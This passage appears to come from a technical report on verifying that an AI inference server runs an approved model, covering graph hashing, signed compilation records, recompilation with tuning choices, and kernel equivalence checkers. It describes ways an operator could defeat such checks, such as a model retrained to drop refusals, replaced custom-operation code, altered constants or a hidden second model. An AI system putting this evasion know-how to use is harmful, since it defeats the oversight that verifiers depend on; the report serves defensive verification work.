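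The largest gap in this comparison is that it doesn't check the weights, so a model retrained to remove its refusals would pass. The verifier can hash the weights separately, but the hash won't match the published one if the operator's software stores them in a different layout, as vLLM does when it transposes a GPT-2 weight matrix. Converting each array to a standard layout before hashing it would solve this.

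Python code outside the graph can also change the answers. It turns text into tokens, wraps the user's message in a template, chooses the next token from the model's output and may filter the result. Plumbline has separate checks for templates and tokens because a framework can format a conversation wrongly without reporting an error. The two known bugs that Scalify missed were also outside the graph, one of them in the code that stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. The verifier has to rely on the container hash for this code, as it does for code at a graph break.

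A custom operation appears in the graph as a single named node. If the operator replaces the code behind `unified_attention` but keeps the name, the graph still matches. TrainVerify excludes kernel implementations from its proofs. The verifier has to identify the code behind each custom operation by its hash, or allow only operations it can expand into standard ones.

torch.compile may keep several graphs for one function, so checking only the graph from the first request is not enough. Emerge missed two known bugs because its test inputs never triggered the relevant branches, one of which handled long inputs. The verifier could require a single exported graph that accepts a range of shapes, or check every new graph and its guards before the server uses it.

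Finally, the graph doesn't show what else is running on the GPU. The GPU's operator could load the approved model, have its graph checked, and run a second model beside it that answers the real requests. Ruling this out requires a record of every kernel the GPU runs and evidence connecting those kernels to the approved graph.

No attestation service, including NVIDIA's, is known to compare a server's graph with an expected architecture, but nobody seems to have surveyed these services, and a private one could make the comparison without announcing it. A verifier that wanted this check would have to put the software that captures and normalises the graph in the measured image, have the graph's hash recorded in a runtime register such as RTMR[3] before compilation starts, and compare that hash with a list it maintains.

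## Linking an approved graph to the code that runs

A graph hash in a runtime register identifies the graph the server gave its compiler, but the GPU runs compiled kernels. A server with an approved graph can still run a kernel that computes something else, either because the compiler is faulty or because the kernel came from a different graph. To detect this, the verifier can have the compiler sign a record of its work, recompile the graph itself, or check each kernel against the operations it should perform.

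### Faults that the graph does not show

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests the version of XLA that compiles for its TPU processors. The ordinary test suite already took more than a million test runs per pass. Google then added a system that generates new test programs and replays operations from real models, which has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs. Most were silent, meaning the compiled program finished normally but returned wrong numbers. One bug of this kind reached a customer, whose evaluation metrics dropped by a factor of 100 after a compiler update.

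Of the fixes that came from the automated testing, 43% were in the lowest layer, where the compiler turns operations into instructions, and 25% were in the passes that simplify and rewrite HLO. The GPU version of XLA generates code differently, so these shares may not carry over. But one of the bugs shows why reading the graph is not enough. The program measured how much precision a number loses when it is rounded to 16 bits:

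```
q = convert x to 16 bits
u = convert q back to 32 bits
r = x - u
```

If `x` is 0.1, `r` should be about 0.0000244. The optimised HLO was correct and contained both conversions. The code generated from it kept every value in a 32-bit register and skipped the conversions, so it computed `x - x` and returned zero for all 131,072 elements. Splitting the kernel to inspect it made the fault disappear, because the pieces passed their results through 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding.

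PyTorch has similar problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile return wrong results without an error. Of these, 44 were in stages that run after graph capture, with 21 in the stage that breaks operators into simpler ones and 23 in the stage that generates low-level code. Together, five existing compiler-testing tools found only 33.8% of the bugs the researchers tried them on.

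Another five bugs came from reusing the wrong graph. In one, a model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the guards did not detect that a counter had changed. Even if a verifier had approved every graph in this program, PyTorch would still have run the wrong one.

These studies count known bugs, so they don't measure how likely a particular model is to be affected. An attacker who controls compilation can also deliberately change a model's behaviour.

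### Having the compiler sign what it did

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) builds ordinary software, not GPU kernels, inside a measured confidential virtual machine. It records the source code, dependencies, compiler tools, build environment and output hashes in one document, then puts the document's SHA-256 hash in the CPU's attestation report, in a field that software can fill in. The CPU signs the report, so its signature covers the document too. The verifier checks that signature and compares a few hashes, without repeating the build.

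No published system appears to do this for machine learning compilers, so the rest of this design is reasoning. With invented values, the statement for one compilation might be:

```
graph:     a3f0...   (HLO before optimisation)
compiler:  77c2...   (XLA, Triton, LLVM, NVIDIA's assembler)
flags:     5be1...   (every compiler option)
GPU type:  H100
output:    e91b...   (the finished kernel)
```

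One signature has to cover all five lines. If the compiler signed the graph and the output separately, an operator could pair the signature for the approved graph with the signature for a kernel compiled from a different graph. If the statement left out the flags, the operator could turn on options the verifier would refuse, such as letting the compiler rearrange floating-point arithmetic. The verifier can compare the GPU type in the statement with the hardware model in the GPU's attestation token. With XLA, the statement should also include a hash of the whole executable, because it contains the order in which the kernels run.

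*Attestable Audit* (2026) uses a shorter version with three hashes, for the source code, the build configuration and the finished artifact. The verifier sees only the hashes, which would suit an operator who wants to keep its kernels secret, but someone the verifier trusts would have to approve the graph identified by the first hash.

Signing works even if the compiler's output varies, because the signed statement records the hash of whichever kernel the autotuner picks. The host could disturb the timings by running other work on the GPU, but this would only lead the autotuner to pick another kernel that the approved compiler had generated. Signing also shortens the allowlist. The company in the earlier example would approve 3 build images and at most 18 graphs, one for each combination of release and input range, instead of 14,400 kernel hashes.

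The verifier has to trust the CPU's manufacturer, the build image and the compiler. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks on the machine. They also don't claim to prove a compiler correct, so a faulty compiler would still sign its faulty kernels.

The verifier also needs to know that the build image is genuine. With Kettle, it can rebuild the image from public source and compare the measurements, but it can't rebuild NVIDIA's assembler, which is closed source. *Attestable Audit* also accepts a builder whose binaries are public, so a hash of the assembler that NVIDIA distributes might be enough. Few clients would do this work themselves. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of builds for confidential computing, notes that auditing source code and compiling it to obtain a trusted measurement takes more expertise than most end users have.

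The program that records the hashes also needs protection from the compiler. Arko and Asad describe an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues that runs the build in a sandbox inside the virtual machine, because a build may run arbitrary code from the project. The same risk applies to torch.compile, which can run custom Python passes and unpickle cache entries. Kettle doesn't have an inner sandbox yet.

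Signing suits TensorRT better than the other two methods do, because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the engine. The signed statement would contain the hashes of the ONNX file, the builder, its configuration and the finished engine. TensorRT-RTX compiles kernels on the user's machine, so a second signed statement would have to cover those.

Galanou and colleagues' recorder produced signed evidence in milliseconds, far less time than a compilation usually takes, so a server could sign each kernel it compiles after a cache miss.

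### Repeating the compilation with the operator's tuning choices

A verifier who doesn't want to trust the operator's build machine can compile the approved graph itself and compare the result with the kernel on the server. Autotuning makes this harder because the verifier doesn't know which candidate kernels were chosen. Ringlein and colleagues' autotuner tried 450 candidates for one attention layer. If a model had 30 tuned kernels with that many candidates each, the verifier might have to compile 13,500 kernels to find the right ones, but only 30 if the server reported its choices.

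The verifier doesn't need to trust the report, because a false one leads to a kernel that doesn't match. No published system appears to work this way, but XLA already has most of the parts. Suppose a server with an H100 runs the example function from the XLA discussion:

1. Measured software on the server hashes the unoptimised HLO and adds the hash to RTMR[3]. The verifier finds this hash on its list.
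2. XLA fuses the operations, times several kernels and saves its choice to a file, which the server sends to the verifier. In simplified form, the file might say:

```
device:  H100
hlo:     convert, multiply matrices, scale by 0.125, negate
choice:  Triton, tile size 64 × 64 × 64, split 1, stages 1, warps 4
```

3. The verifier checks that the device matches the GPU's attestation token and that every setting is in a permitted set. For example, it might allow tile sizes of 32, 64 and 128.
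4. It gives its own copy of XLA the approved HLO and the file, and turns on the flag that stops compilation if a tuning record is missing. According to OpenXLA, XLA loads the tuning results and runs the other compilation steps normally.
5. It hashes the finished kernel and compares the hash with the one that the server recorded when it loaded its own kernel.

If the server reports a tile size of 64 but ran a kernel with a tile size of 32, the hashes differ. They also differ if somebody changed 0.125 to 0.25 in the server's kernel, because the verifier takes the constant from the approved graph, not the tuning file. If the tuning file shows that XLA used cuBLAS for the matrix product, the verifier can't recompile NVIDIA's code, so it has to look for the loaded kernel in an approved copy of the library.

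The set of permitted compiler settings matters because unusual settings are more likely to expose compiler bugs. Google found that they do so reliably enough that it now also uses its autotuner to find bugs. Cano and colleagues explain that the autotuner compares each candidate's output with that of the compiler's default configuration. A verifier could run the same comparison in advance and permit only the settings that pass.

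The verifier may not need an H100. The `hlo-opt` tool can produce the PTX from a description of the GPU, and NVIDIA's assembler can translate the PTX into machine code. But the verifier must use the same versions of XLA and the assembler as the server. The same approach might work for torch.compile, whose tuning cache could supply the tuning choices. But TorchInductor writes the GPU's properties into the kernel source, so the verifier may need a GPU of the same model.

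Recompilation takes about as long as an ordinary build minus the timing step. The verifier can keep the result, so it recompiles only once for each new set of choices. It has to trust its own copy of the compiler and the server's record of the kernels loaded.

### Do identical inputs give identical bytes?

The comparison in step 5 works only if Triton, LLVM (the compiler framework Triton uses to produce PTX) and NVIDIA's assembler, `ptxas`, always turn the same input into the same bytes. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for any of the three.

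The indirect evidence on whether compilation is repeatable is mixed. OpenXLA names only autotuning as a cause of differences between compilations, which suggests that the other steps are stable. However, it is explaining why numerical results vary and doesn't promise byte-identical output. The changing number that a developer found in a compiled constant's name came from NVIDIA's C++ compiler. Triton doesn't use that compiler's C++ front end, but the example shows that not all of NVIDIA's tools give repeatable output.

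The assembler, `ptxas`, is the hardest part to judge. According to *Warpline* (2026), a paper on tracing GPU kernels, it selects the instructions, assigns the registers and schedules the work. It may do this the same way every time, but outsiders can't read its source code to confirm this.

Repeating builds with fixed tuning settings would show whether a verifier's own versions produce the same kernel each time. Comparing the PTX and the `.cubin` files separately would show whether any variation starts before the assembler. If the instructions differ between builds, a mismatch does not show tampering, and the verifier needs another method for that step.

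Recompilation works poorly for TensorRT because a rebuilt engine may have different bytes even if the editable timing cache carries over the operator's choices. Matching tactic names would not show that the code is the same.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes having the operator supply a cryptographic proof that a specific compiler turned a given source program into a given binary. This would avoid both recompiling and trusting special hardware. Using it for GPU kernels would require running NVIDIA's closed assembler inside the proof system, which nobody seems to have tried.

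### Checking that a kernel does what the graph says

Signing and recompiling both rely on the compiler being correct. The verifier has to compare what the kernel computes with what the graph specifies to catch compiler mistakes. With XLA, it can make this comparison one fusion at a time.

Google's tool for TPUs cuts each fusion out of the graph, runs it by itself and compares the output with that of an unfused version on the same hardware and that of a slow software evaluator. Google used this tool to trace the missing 16-bit rounding to one kernel. Google has contributed the part that cuts up the graph to the OpenXLA project.

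Random test inputs can cause false alarms. If a fusion contains a square root, for example, some of the inputs will be negative, and the outputs will disagree for reasons unrelated to the compiler. To avoid this, Google's tool works backwards through the operations to find a valid range for each input. Cano and colleagues say that even 5% false alarms would make engineers ignore the results. At the same rate, a verifier that blocks a server after a failed test would cause regular outages.

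Ordinary tests can also miss races, where the result depends on which of two threads reaches a memory location first. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) looks for races by delaying selected memory operations in the finished GPU binary. If the output changes by even one bit, the kernel has a problem. The test needs no source code and took a median of 88 seconds per kernel.

RESOLVE then has AI agents write simpler versions of the kernel and of a trusted reference. Each simplified version must return exactly the same bits as its original in tests. The agents then write a proof that the two simplified versions compute the same function on real numbers, and a proof checker verifies it. The method found two incorrect kernels that had already passed the usual tests of a public benchmark. Because only tests connect each original to its simplified version, the method does not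 prove that the original kernel matches the reference.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, prove equality directly from the PTX. Their tool, Volta, runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers and ends with a formula for each output. It does the same for a simple reference kernel and checks whether the formulas are equal. For one entry of the example function, with floating-point inputs and only two terms in the sum, the formulas might be:

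```
reference:  -(0.125 × (a1×b1 + a2×b2))
optimised:  (-0.125×a2)×b2 + (-0.125×a1)×b1
altered:    -(0.25 × (a1×b1 + a2×b2))
```

The first two multiply out to the same terms, so Volta would accept the optimised kernel. The third gives different terms, so Volta would reject the changed constant that WarpGuard's hash misses and Honeycomb's safety proof allows.

Volta took a little over two minutes to verify a typical matrix multiplication kernel and about 2 minutes 40 seconds to verify an optimised attention kernel. At two minutes each, verifying a build with 200 kernels would take less than seven hours on one processor core and would be needed only once.

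Volta handles only kernels whose array sizes, branches and memory addresses are known in advance. It doesn't support asynchronous copies, which many fast matrix kernels use. It compares only one block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way.

Volta also works with exact real numbers and ignores conversions between floating-point formats, which hides the kind of fault that Google found. It would presumably reduce both the correct kernel and the faulty one to `x - x` and accept them as equal.

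Yang and colleagues built a checker for the narrower question of whether two compiled kernels return exactly the same bits. It reads both kernels' PTX and compares the order in which they add numbers, along with details such as rounding. In tests on 51,152 compiled configurations, whenever the checker certified two kernels as identical, their outputs matched on every test input.

The checker helps with long allowlists. It put all configurations of the matrix multiplication kernel in one group, so a verifier could test one configuration thoroughly and accept the rest. It was much less useful for flash attention, where it found about ten times as many groups as there were distinct outputs. Yang and colleagues also built the checker into Triton's autotuner, which can then restrict its search to configurations that give the same bits as a chosen reference.

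Neither Volta nor this checker covers what happens after PTX. Yang and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's assembler may reorder additions when it turns PTX into machine code, so the verifier still needs a signed statement or a recompilation for that step.

Closed-source kernels are harder to validate. NVIDIA ships cuBLAS and cuDNN as binaries, with no source or PTX to examine (Vedadi Gargary et al.), and TensorRT's compiled kernels probably present the same difficulty. The race test should still work on these kernels, but for everything else the verifier needs to check, it can only run the engine and a reference model on the same inputs and compare the results.

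Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS does its additions and wrote open Triton kernels to match. On a GB300, these kernels returned the same bytes as cuBLAS for 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. The other 60 triggered the cuBLAS bug that drops terms. An operator could run the open kernels instead of cuBLAS, but on larger matrix products they reached only 56% to 93% of its speed.

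### Using the methods together

The methods complement each other, though nobody appears to have combined them. For the example function, the verifier could first test the kernel with a tile size of 64 against the slow reference, then use Yang and colleagues' checker to find the other tile sizes that give the same bits. These would form the permitted set. When a server reported its choice, the verifier would recompile the kernel and compare the bytes. The server could still pick the fastest permitted kernel for its GPU, and the verifier would know that it gives the same bits as the tested kernel.

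If the assembler does not produce repeatable output, a signed statement from a measured build machine could replace the recompilation. For TensorRT, the most practical combination is probably a signed statement for the engine, followed by unannounced tests against a reference model while the server is running.
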